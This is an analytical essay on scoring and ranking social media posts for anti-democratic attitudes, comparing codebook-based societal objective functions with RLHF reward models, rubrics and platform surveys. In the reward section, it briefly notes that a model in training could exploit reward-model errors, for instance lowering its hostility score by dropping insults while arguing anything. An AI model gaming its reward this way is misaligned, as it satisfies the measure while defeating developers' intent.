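Here E(x) is the engagement score of post x, such as the weighted sum of predicted likes, reposts and replies used by the platform X, and c(x) is the post's construct score. The weight λ is how much engagement a platform will give up to avoid one point of construct score.

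This example uses three of the invented posts from earlier, and c is the number of yeses from the eight yes-or-no questions. The engagement scores for the "Traitors" and county budget posts come from the calculation with X's newer weights. The score for the polling-station post, which calmly proposes closing half the polling stations in the other side's districts, is made up.

| Post | E | c | S at λ = 0 | S at λ = 0.02 | S at λ = 0.03 | S at λ = 0.06 |
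|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Traitors" | 0.20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Polling stations | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| County budget | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With no penalty, "Traitors" is on top and the budget is last. At λ = 0.02, the polling-station post takes the lead. At 0.03, "Traitors" also falls below the budget, and at 0.06 the budget comes first. In general, posts a and b change places at

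λ = (E(a) − E(b)) / (c(a) − c(b))

which gives about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05 for the three swaps. So for any λ between 0.017 and 0.05, the post at the top of the feed is a proposal to keep opponents from voting. Raising λ gives the construct score more influence, including its mistakes.

The right λ depends on the scale of the engagement score. At λ = 0.02 and a reply weight of 5.0, one extra yes lowers a post's score as much as a drop of 0.4 percentage points in its predicted chance of a reply. With the 2023 weights, "Traitors" had an engagement score of 0.46 and the budget post 0.14, so λ would have had to reach 0.08, rather than 0.025, before the two changed places. Whenever a platform adjusts its engagement weights, it also changes the effect of λ, so whoever is responsible for λ has to set it again.

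At λ = 0, the formula gives an ordinary engagement feed. If λ is large enough, the formula sorts by construct score and uses engagement only to break ties, which is close to Jia and colleagues' downranking feed.

A platform could also give each of the eight variables its own weight. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* does this for 19 personal values. GPT-4o rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and users choose a weight for each value between −1 and 1. The post's score is the sum of the ratings multiplied by their weights. If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, a post about security needs four times the rating to rank as high as one about tradition. In the example above, counting support for undemocratic practices four times would give the polling-station post the same penalty as "Traitors", so the polling-station post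 would stay below "Traitors" at any λ.

A weighted sum still can't express every preference. For example, it can't penalise insults only when they accompany a call for violence.

*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of sum with a library of 78 values. Neither system's formula includes the engagement score, but engagement still matters because X has already used it to select the posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* mentions that engagement could be another weight in the sum. None of these studies tested a formula that includes both values and engagement, so there are no measurements of how much engagement a platform would lose at each λ.

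### How the field study reranked a live feed

Piccardi and colleagues couldn't change X's formula and could only rearrange the posts that X had already selected. Their software worked as follows:

1. A participant opens the "For You" feed in a browser, and X sends a batch of 35 posts, five of which are ads. A browser extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and forwards it to the researchers' server.
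2. A small classifier picks out the political posts, which takes about half a second.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo answers the eight yes-or-no questions about each political post. About a third of the posts that participants viewed before the intervention were political, so a typical batch has around ten of them.
4. Posts with at least four yeses count as AAPA. In the feeds meant to contain fewer of them, the server takes these posts out of the batch, stores them, and puts them back further down if the participant scrolls that far.
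5. The extension passes the altered batch to X's page, which displays it like any other.

The control group's feeds went through the same steps, but the server returned them in their original order, so both groups had the same delay.

The server had no access to X's full stock of posts, so to increase the AAPA posts in a feed, it used posts that X had recommended in the past 24 hours to other participants with the same political leaning. It picked one at random from the 100 with the highest scores and inserted it at a random position.

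The published version of the study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), describes the experiment as using a large language model to rerank posts. More precisely, the language model answered the questions, and a fixed rule reranked the posts.

### When downranking amounts to removal

The rule moves an AAPA post down by

position × score × 10

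places. For a post in third position with a score of 5, that is 3 × 5 × 10 = 150 places, which takes it to position 153. The median participant viewed 94 posts in an entire day. They would also have had to reach the post in one continuous scrolling session, since that was the only way for it to reappear. Most participants would never have seen it again.

The same is true of almost every AAPA post in the first batch. The only exceptions, which land within the first 94 places, are a post originally in first position and a post in second position with a score of exactly 4. From the third position on, even the minimum score of 4 moves a post down at least 120 places.

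Multiplying by position has the odd effect that, for a given score, the post people are most likely to see falls the fewest places. A post at the top with the maximum score of 8 falls to position 81, while a much milder one in position 20 with a score of 4 falls to 820. The rule does keep posts with equal scores in their original order.

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a guide for other researchers, describes complete removal as "an extreme form of down-ranking". The penalty in the field study was already fairly extreme by that standard. The treatment group saw 91.2% fewer AAPA posts than the control group, which for a reader isn't very different from removal.

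It makes more difference to the people who write the posts. A downranked post is still on its author's profile, and it can still appear in the chronological feed, which the extension left alone. In the experiment, an author lost a few hundred potential readers at most. But if X applied the same penalty to everyone, the author of a post with a score of 5 would lose nearly all of their "For You" audience, even though X would not have deleted anything. People who object to removal because it limits speech would have much the same reason to object to this penalty.

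The field study is therefore better evidence about nearly removing posts than about moving them down slightly. Piccardi and colleagues did not test a penalty of 10 or 20 places, which might affect readers much less.

The cut-off also makes the penalty very sensitive to single answers. A post in third position with three yeses stays there, but a fourth yes moves it down 120 places. A post that expresses the four variables that tend to occur together, which include partisan animosity and social distance, is therefore pushed out of view, while a post that expresses only the three strictly antidemocratic attitudes stays in third position.

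The three factors that GPT-3.5 detected most often in participants' political posts were social distance, biased evaluation and partisan animosity, so the rule probably acted mostly on hostile or one-sided posts. Unlike the rule, the formula with λ has no jump, because every yes adds the same penalty.

### Delay and cost

The whole procedure delayed the feed by about three seconds. According to *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, this mostly matters when a user first opens the feed, because X loads later batches in the background while the user reads. Earlier research cited in the guide found that people tolerate waits of up to two seconds well and like a website noticeably less when waits exceed four seconds. Only 24 of the 1,256 participants mentioned the delay in the final survey.

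Other systems that query a language model in real time are slower. *Alexandria* takes five to ten seconds to gather about 70 posts and score them with GPT-4o-mini, though much of that time is spent waiting for X to send enough posts. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), GPT-5 takes several minutes to rate posts against preferences that users have described in an interview.

A large platform has far less time. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) gives LinkedIn's limit as a few hundred milliseconds, at tens of thousands of requests per second. Three seconds is fine for an experiment with volunteers but about ten times too slow for LinkedIn.

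However, a platform could score a post once, soon after it is published, and look up the score whenever the post is a candidate for someone's feed. This would work because the answers to the eight questions depend only on the post, whereas the probability of a reply depends on who is reading, so the platform has to predict it separately for each user. Piccardi and colleagues used a version of this approach, storing every post's score so that a popular post that appeared in several feeds needed scoring only once.

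*Social Media Feed Elicitation* points out that scoring posts in advance avoids the delay but costs more, because the model has to rate posts continuously, including many that hardly anyone will see. A platform could save money by waiting to score a post until it has, say, a thousand views, but until then the post would be ranked without any penalty.

### Distilling the rater into a smaller model

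A scorer that needs less compute would help with both problems. In distillation, a large model labels many examples and a small model learns to predict those labels. The small model can then do this one task quickly without the large model. Jia and colleagues suggested this as future work for their own rater.

The field study, for example, built its filter for political posts by training a small language model on GPT-4's labels. Piccardi and colleagues selected 300 Twitter users across the political spectrum, based on which members of Congress they followed, and recreated their chronological feeds for two weeks in July 2023. They randomly sampled 50,000 posts from these feeds and had GPT-4 label each one as political or not. About a third were political. They then trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, on 45,000 of the labeled posts and kept 5,000 for testing.

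Piccardi and colleagues report that the filter's F1 against GPT-4's labels was .936 on all 5,000 test posts, though the precision and recall they print give about .928. By either figure, the small model learned to copy GPT-4 well. People mostly agreed with its labels too. On 300 of the test posts, each labelled by three people, its F1 against the majority label was .913.

Distilling the eight AAPA questions would be harder, for several reasons.

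Some of the attitudes are rare. The coders found support for undemocratic practices in 1% of the Facebook posts they coded. If it is as uncommon in political posts on X, 45,000 posts drawn the same way would contain only about 150 examples, and the researchers would have to search for more deliberately.

The small model would also copy the large one's mistakes, such as GPT-4's many false positives on undemocratic practices. A test against GPT-4's labels would score these mistakes as correct. Only a test against human labels would reveal them, so the .913 is the more useful of the two figures.

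A distilled model can go out of date. The political filter was trained on posts from July 2023, but the experiment ran in July and August 2024, during a presidential campaign. The human-labelled test posts also came from the 2023 sample, so they can't show how well the filter recognised political posts in summer 2024. Researchers can correct a definition in a prompt by editing a sentence, but to correct a distilled model they have to label new examples and train it again.

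There is at least one live feed that used a trained scorer for related constructs. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports on several ranking algorithms, one of which ordered posts by

bridging − ½ persuasion − ½ toxicity

where bridging stands for features of constructive conversation. The scores came from a version of Google's PaLM 2 model that had learned from people's annotations, so this was ordinary training on human labels and not distillation from a larger model. The algorithms had a strict time limit, which they met more than 95% of the time. As in the other studies, training went into the scorer, while a fixed formula did the ranking.

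### Using the score as a reward

The score could also be a training target for a system that writes text. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, some procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. With H(y) as a measure of how helpful an answer y is, the reward could have the same form as the ranking formula:

R(y) = H(y) − λ · c(y)

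After training, the model would tend to write less hostile text without anyone having to score its answers.

Errors in the score would matter more in training than in a feed, because a ranking rule can only choose among existing posts, while a model in training can produce whatever text gets the best reward. Under Jia and colleagues' original codebook, a model could lower its score by leaving out exclamation marks and insults, whatever it argued for.

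As of December 2026, no published ranking model or language model seems to have been trained on the anti-democratic attitudes score. The closest example is *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used political bias scores as a reward to train a model to treat comparable subjects on the left and right alike, for instance by criticising socialism and capitalism with equal rigour. The scoring guide lists 38 manipulation techniques in seven categories, such as demanding stronger evidence from one side. The researchers drew up this list themselves, so it isn't an established social-science measure, and the reward is not strictly a societal objective function.

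The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. For each topic, they prepared one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then placed each new answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and a 3 earned the highest reward.

Rewarding balance alone would have taught the model to hedge or refuse, since an empty answer favours no side. Phan and colleagues therefore multiplied the balance reward by a helpfulness reward, and mixed in other prompts on which they rewarded only helpfulness. Multiplying is stricter than subtracting a penalty, because the product is zero whenever the helpfulness reward is zero. With a penalty, as in R(y) = H(y) − λ · c(y), a useless but inoffensive answer can still beat a helpful one with a high construct score if λ is large.

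After training on about 500 prompts of each kind, the model's score for even treatment of the two sides rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the larger commercial models tested reached 47.4% and 87.6%. GPT-5.5 assigned these scores, so the improvement isn't just from the model learning Gemini's quirks as a judge. But GPT-5.5 checked for the same 38 techniques, and if the list leaves out an important kind of bias, neither judge would have penalised it.

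## How this differs from a reward model trained on human preferences

Phan and colleagues started from a written list of what to avoid. Chatbot developers have more often started without one, instead asking people which of two answers to the same prompt is better. They then train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict these choices and use it to score the chatbot's answers during training.

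Like a reward model, a societal objective function takes a text and returns a number, so a developer could use either one in the same training run or feed. In Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), Bernstein and colleagues accept that human feedback gives developers some way to shape AI systems, but describe the social sciences as "a rich untapped vein". How much the social sciences can add depends on what people's choices between two answers leave out.

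### From pairs of outputs to a reward

Researchers had trained simple systems on human comparisons for years before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Working with simulated robots and Atari games, they wanted to train systems on goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula, such as a robot doing a backflip.

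A person watched two video clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The person could also call it a tie or decline to compare the clips. In the experiments with contractors, they took three to five seconds on average to answer. The robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

To get from choices to a reward, let r(a) be the number that the reward model gives to output a. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

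P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The predicted probability that a person prefers the response with the higher reward is 73% when the rewards differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

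Training adjusts the rewards until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. When a person has chosen a over b, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = −log σ(r(a) − r(b))

Suppose r(a) is 1.5 and r(b) is 0.5, so the model predicts that people will choose a 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the next person chooses a and 1.31 if they choose b, and the correction to the two rewards is almost three times as large for b. Over many labels, the rewards settle where the predicted shares match the actual ones as closely as the model allows. If everybody always chose a, no finite difference between the rewards would give an exact match. Christiano and colleagues limited the rewards partly by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

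A reward model trained on human preferences uses only the difference between two answers' rewards to predict which one people will prefer. Adding 100 to every reward changes none of the predictions, so zero has no natural meaning. The model can rank two answers, but the comparisons it is trained on don't record whether both are harmful. A construct score doesn't have this limitation, because if a post gets no "yes" answers on the eight questions, the rater found none of the eight attitudes in it.

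In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training set must have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

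The final step trains the language model itself, which researchers in this field call the policy. If x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π₀ the model as it was before this step, training raises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from π₀. The reward model was trained only on answers like those π₀ produces and is less reliable on very different ones, so the penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors.

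The policy that maximises this expression gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If two answers are equally likely under π₀ and their rewards differ by 2, the policy is 7.4 times as likely to give the higher-reward answer as the other at β = 1, and 55 times as likely at β = 0.5.

The method caught on because of its results. Contractors preferred the trained model's answers to plain GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of a trained model with less than a hundredth as many parameters to GPT-3's.

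The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the field grew from these core methods into a broader set of techniques called post-training. By September 2026, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) listed three common sources of reward: models of human preferences, automatic checks for tasks such as mathematics and coding, and rubrics, which are written criteria that a language model applies to each answer. According to *CDRRM* (2026), the Bradley–Terry formula is still the basis for training on pairs. Reward models that return a single number still lead the standard benchmarks, though *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) argues that their scores are opaque and prone to bias from surface features.

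### A cost that no label records

Suppose a town of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans all use the same chatbot to write posts about a local election. The chatbot offers each person a calm draft that explains their position and a hostile draft that calls the other side traitors. Posting the calm draft gives the author 2 units of personal benefit. Posting the hostile draft gives the author 4, because it gets more attention from their friends, but it also reduces the benefit to each person on the other side by 0.1, perhaps because neighbours become a little less willing to deal with each other.

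Each writer chooses between their own two drafts, and these choices are the preference labels. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, writers pick the hostile draft with probability σ(4 − 2), or about 88%. Given enough labels, the reward model learns to score the hostile draft 2 points higher.

| | Calm draft | Hostile draft |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the author | 2 | 4 |
| Cost to the other side (50 × 0.1) | 0 | 5 |
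| Net effect on the town | 2 | −1 |
| Learned reward, with calm set to 0 | 0 | 2 |

This reward model is perfect by the usual standards, since it predicts people's choices as well as any model could. Yet if training makes every post hostile, each person gains 4 from their own post and loses a total of 5 from the 50 posts on the other side, ending up at −1 when they could have had 2. Economists call this kind of harm to third parties an externality.

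The labels already come from everyone in town, but the people harmed by a given post did not rate that post. A larger or more balanced group of raters wouldn't fix this.

The developer could ask Republicans to compare the two drafts by a Democrat. Each of them is better off by 0.1 with the calm draft, so they choose the hostile one 47.5% of the time. This preference is in the right direction, but distinguishing it from a coin toss takes about 3,100 labels (at the same 5% significance and 80% power as in the earlier calculation). A reward model can pool evidence from many similar drafts, so it might still learn the preference. But the harm is divided among 50 people, while the benefit goes to one person whose preference is easy to detect.

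The result also depends on the ratio of readers' labels to authors' labels. With one reader's label for every author's label, the hostile draft still wins 68% of comparisons. The calm draft needs at least 16 readers per author to win a majority, and with 50, the ratio in the town, it wins only 52%.

Scoring with a codebook avoids this problem because the rater looks for hostility in the draft whether or not the author likes it. Suppose the hostile draft gets four yeses and the calm one gets none. If we use the learned reward as H in the previous section's formula, R = H − λ · c, the calm draft scores higher once λ is above 0.5. The true harm of 5 corresponds to a λ of 1.25, but the codebook doesn't supply this number, so someone has to choose it. The codebook also doesn't establish that hostile posts do any damage. I assumed they do when I set the town's numbers, but testing this in real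 towns would require experiments.

### Point by point

The table compares the reward model of Ouyang and colleagues with the societal objective function of Jia and colleagues, as typical examples of the two methods.

| | Reward model | Societal objective function |
|---|---|---|
| What people label | Which of several answers is better | How strongly a post promotes each of eight attitudes |
| Who labels | About 40 contractors | Two researchers, whose ratings serve to check the language-model rater |
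| Where the definition of "good" sits | In the contractors' judgement and their instructions, and then in the model's parameters | In the construct, the codebook and the prompts |
| Labelled data | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 405 posts |
| How to change it | Collect new labels and train again | Edit the codebook or prompt and check it again |
| Disagreement | Becomes a probability | The codebook's authors settle it in advance |
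| Typical error | Adopts the raters' tastes and misses costs to others | Misses whatever the codebook leaves out and counts tone as substance |

Some of these contrasts are weaker in practice. For example, labelling instructions are a kind of codebook. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered contractors' questions in a chat room, and acknowledge that the model therefore reflects their own preferences too. They suspect the trained model's answers were so hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one can know. One answer was that there was no way to predict accurately what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed.

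That error passed from an instruction into the labels, then into the reward model, and finally into the chatbot. Nobody could have found it by looking at the reward model's parameters. But anyone who reads Jia and colleagues' codebook closely can work out that a cheerful post about a new bridge scores worse than a calm proposal to close the other side's polling stations. Being able to find such a mistake by reading the rules is probably the codebook's clearest advantage. Someone still has to look for it, though, and the experiments used the rules with that flaw in them.

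The codebook approach does use less data, but the comparison makes it look more data-efficient than it is. GPT-4 had already learned what an insult is from an enormous amount of text, so the 405 posts are only the data needed to add one more construct to a model that was very expensive to train.

Both methods have a problem with disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the team collected only one label for most comparisons. In those cases, a minority's consistent objection looks the same as carelessness.

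Training can then magnify a narrow majority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer a, and 40% prefer answer b because they find answer a insulting. The learned difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives answer a 98% of the time. The formula doesn't account for how strongly the 40% object. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority, labels from that group might deserve more weight.

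Data scored with a codebook don't record this sort of disagreement. For example, the score doesn't reflect the view of a citizen who thinks that refusing to work with the other party is sometimes a democratic duty.

### What both methods have in common

Neither method measures a text's effect on society. Early in their project, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to mark answers that were "potentially harmful". They stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the answers. Instead, contractors recorded things they could see in the text, such as whether it contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

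Jia and colleagues did something similar when they turned a question about readers' attitudes into a search for name-calling and exaggeration. Both teams also found that the worst content was rare. Hardly any of the Facebook posts supported undemocratic practices, and several harm categories came up too seldom in OpenAI's data to show a significant difference between models.

The two methods are also less independent than they appear in the table, because OpenAI trained both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human preferences. When one of these models rates a post for "partisan name-calling", its rating may partly reflect what paid contractors considered rude. It is unknown how much this affects the construct scores, but researchers could get some idea by giving the same codebook to versions of a model from before and after preference training and comparing both sets of ratings with those of human coders.

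### Asking raters about society

The town example somewhat understates what preference labels can capture, because the people in it judged only what was good for themselves. The Bradley–Terry formula works with any question. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to consider harm, and told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. During training, though, the researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user and left the harder design decisions for later.

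If a developer asked people whether the bridge post or the polling-station post was worse for democracy, surely nearly everyone would answer correctly, but the codebook gets it wrong. People can recognise a threat that nobody thought to list, and Christiano and colleagues used human judgement to teach a backflip for the same reason. Human labels can also reflect new slogans and insults if the developer keeps collecting labels.

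Some evidence suggests that a reward model can learn more than the quirks of its own raters. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward model predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors it had learned from. However, all of the contractors had passed the same screening test, and most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. We can therefore infer little about whether a model trained on one party's supporters would predict the choices of the other party's supporters.

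Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) describes a survey that showed people two stories and asked which they would rather see. The company then checked whether its feed would have ranked the chosen story higher. These choices are ordinary preference labels, applied to a feed. Facebook's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) announces tests of another question, whether people found a post inspirational.

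In between, Facebook asked users the question closest to a societal objective, which was whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and trained a model on the answers. The company called the result P(Bad for the World), which The Information explains as the probability that a user would rate a post as bad for the world. Users rated posts one at a time instead of comparing them, but the approach is otherwise the same as with a reward model trained on preferences: collect judgements, learn to predict them, and rank by the prediction.

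Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, described the results using an internal summary reviewed by the New York Times. Posts that reached many users were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". When Facebook moved posts with a high predicted probability of this rating down the feed, users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The summary called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

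The team then tried a weaker version, which demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved this version. A spokesman told the newspaper that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

This is a rare public example of a platform choosing something like λ. It set the penalty about as high as it could without losing visits, or at least it rejected the one higher setting that Roose and colleagues describe. They give no figures for the size of either effect and don't mention any measurement of users' attitudes, so we can't tell whether showing fewer "bad for the world" posts had a better effect on the world.

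Facebook built an objective around this kind of feedback, although Jia and colleagues mention this survey and object that such feedback is too limited in scale for that purpose. A model trained on answers about only a small sample of posts can predict the answers for the rest. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* were already using surveys about single items.

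The accuracy of the predictions is a bigger worry. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. GPT-4's correlation with Jia and colleagues' coders was 0.754. The two figures aren't really comparable, because the coders were applying shared rules, while users were giving personal opinions that no model could predict perfectly. Still, a platform that wants to penalise individual posts would be relying on a noisy signal.

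The meaning of the answers is also unclear. Several participants at the workshop had found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company settled on "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey served partly to justify demotions the company already had in mind, and its agreement with those measures does not independently confirm them.

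*What on social media is bad for the world?*, which reports a series of surveys up to February 2024, asked Americans what effects they expected from such posts. The most common answer, at 22.7%, was that they would mislead people. Another 21% chose more hate, fear or anger between groups, 17.7% chose political polarisation and 16.5% chose a higher risk of violence. (The same four percentages appear in the article's list of topics, so at least one of the lists may contain a copying error.) These answers suggest that some people have harm to democracy in mind, but a model trained on the single question would mix that harm with false health advice and much else. A codebook at least keeps the eight variables separate until they are added together.

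### Approval from both sides

Another way to improve preference labels is to require approval from people who usually disagree. X's Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to posts, does this. Internal research at Facebook in 2020 found that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than those popular with only one side.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested a version called Diverse Approval in a field experiment on three platforms. GPT-4o-mini rated how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" the average Republican would find a post, from 1 to 5, and did the same for the average Democrat. The post's score was the lower of the two ratings:

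r(x) = min( r_D(x), r_R(x) )

A post's score is the lower of its ratings from Democrats and Republicans, and posts that scored at least 3 could replace the political posts in a participant's feed. A post that Democrats rate 5 and Republicans rate 1 has the same average as a post that both rate 3, but its score is only 1, so it is excluded.

This rule would reject the hostile drafts in the town, since half the readers would hate them. It would also reject the proposal to close the other side's polling stations, which the codebook allows. So it fixes much of the externality problem without a definition of harm to democracy.

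However, it would also reject an accurate report that one party's officials had tampered with ballots, because that party's supporters wouldn't enjoy reading it. And it protects only the two groups whose opinions it counts, Republicans and Democrats, so it could accept a post that mocks recent immigrants if both groups liked it.

GPT-4o-mini estimated how Republicans and Democrats would rate the posts, and the team didn't systematically validate the estimates. The arm therefore tested a language model's estimates of what each party likes, not ratings from party members. On its own, it produced no statistically significant reduction in polarisation.

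### Constitutions, rules and rubrics

Several newer methods combine written criteria with learned rewards. The best known is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a list of principles in plain language, such as a preference for the less harmful of two answers. The language model first criticises and rewrites its own answers against these principles, and trains on the improved versions. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human labels for harmlessness. People still label helpfulness, and a reward model learns from both kinds of label.

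When written principles guide the labels used to train a reward model, part of the definition of "good" is in a text that anyone can read. But the principles only influence the labels, and the reward model can still learn something from the labels that the principles don't mention. After changing a principle, the developer has to generate new labels and train again.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, are closer to a codebook. Researchers break a policy into short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "the refusal contains a brief apology" or "the refusal sounds judgemental". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The method then adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the reward from a reward model trained on human preferences.

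OpenAI's method has nearly the same structure as the eight yes-or-no questions combined with a helpfulness reward. The main difference is that OpenAI's researchers took their statements from the company's rules for how its models should behave.

Rubrics can differ from prompt to prompt. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria for a given prompt, each covering one aspect of quality, such as factual correctness or tone. For a question about postal voting, the criteria might be whether the answer explains how officials check signatures and whether it cites evidence on fraud. A language model judges each criterion, and the reward combines the judgements. Training therefore depends heavily on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out.

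*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested the approach in medicine and science, comparing rubrics written for each prompt with one fixed list of generic criteria. The fixed list did worse because it missed what particular prompts required. Codebooks still need one list for every post, because a feed can only use the scores to rank posts if they measure the same thing each time. A rubric for medical answers can change with each prompt because it only has to pick out the better answer to one question.

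Many rubrics are also derived from preference labels. *OpenRubrics* (2025) trains a model to write criteria from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), on image generation, keeps a rubric only if a judge using it reaches the original preference. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning* trains both the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it to predict people's choices.

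In the imaginary town, a method of this kind would derive criteria such as "rallies the author's supporters" from the authors' choices. The developer could at least read such criteria and object to them, which is a real improvement over an unexplained number. But a criterion about the neighbours would not appear, because it wouldn't help predict the labels. It would even count as a mistake, since it would favour the draft most authors rejected.

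*C2* (2026) compares reward models with and without written criteria (rubrics). The researchers trained the models to predict which of two answers was preferable, using 5,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers rated by GPT-4. One version reasoned about each pair without a rubric, while others used rubrics written by the same model or by a larger one, Qwen3-32B. For their own method, the researchers also trained on one helpful and one misleading rubric for nearly every example, so that the reward model would learn when not to rely on a rubric.

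Self-written rubrics lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy, to 52.8% in one comparison. With the new training, a model a quarter the size of Qwen3-32B averaged 78.5%, the same as the ordinary model using Qwen3-32B's rubrics. Written criteria can therefore raise or lower a reward model's accuracy, depending on which model writes them.

The criteria in *C2* had no measurement research behind them. Language models wrote them, and a rubric counted as good if it helped to predict the preferred answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* relied more on experts, and found that rubrics matched human preferences better when their writers could consult reference answers, but this is still a check against preferences. Social scientists test a measure in other ways, for example by checking whether its items are consistent with one another and whether it predicts behaviour that people would not report directly.

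Jia and colleagues' codebook has only part of this kind of support. Voelkel and colleagues asked more than 32,000 people the survey questions, but nobody had tested "emotion or exaggeration" as a sign of support for partisan violence before it went into the prompts. That line of the codebook is about as well supported as a line in a rubric. Researchers can test either one directly by showing people feeds with high and low scores and measuring how they feel about the other party.

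## Experiments with prepared feeds

Jia and colleagues ran this kind of test twice in 2023 on PolitiFeed, a mock platform that looked like an ordinary social media site but contained only the 405 political Facebook posts the team had rated by hand. In the first experiment, Study 1, they built the feeds from those ratings to test whether the measure worked before using a language model to apply it.

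### Seven groups

In March 2023 the team recruited Americans from an online pool of paid participants, screening out anyone who leaned towards neither party. After the team excluded people for failed attention checks and similar problems, 1,380 remained, about 200 in each of seven groups. Six groups read a feed of 60 posts, and the seventh read nothing.

The downranking, remove-and-replace and content-warning feeds described earlier used the anti-democratic attitudes score. Of the other three feeds, one put the most popular posts first, one put the newest first, and one balanced liberal and conservative content.

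Participants spent an average of just under seven minutes on their feed, or about seven seconds per post, and then filled in a survey. The main outcome was the feeling thermometer for the other party, reversed so that a higher number means more animosity. The average score was 74.67, which means participants gave the other party about 25 degrees of warmth on average.

The table compares each group with the engagement group. The last column multiplies each p-value by 21, the number of possible pairs among seven groups, for reasons explained below.

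| Group | Average animosity | Difference from engagement feed | Published p | p after correction for 21 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 78.68 | | | |
| Ideologically balanced | 77.46 | −0.95 | .65 | 1 |
| Content warning | 75.04 | −3.21 | .10 | 1 |
| Remove-and-replace | 74.37 | −4.48 | .04 | .73 |
| Chronological | 73.63 | −4.82 | .02 | .46 |
| Downranking | 73.25 | −4.97 | .02 | .39 |
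| No feed | 70.13 | −8.07 | <.001 | .003 |

(The differences don't exactly match the averages because the statistical model also takes account of party.)

### What the comparison groups show

Jia and colleagues say that the downranking and remove-and-replace feeds reduced partisan animosity, but the reduction was only relative to the engagement feed. People who read the downranked feed were still 3.02 degrees colder towards the other party than people who read nothing, although a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = .19). Participants gave no thermometer rating before reading the feed, so the study can't show that any feed made anyone warmer. More likely, seven minutes of reading about politics makes people colder, and some feeds do this less than others.

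The team had predicted that all three score-based feeds would produce less animosity than both the engagement feed and the chronological feed. Of these six predictions, two were supported at the usual 5% level, both against the engagement feed and none against the chronological one. The paper calls the hypothesis "mostly supported", which overstates these results.

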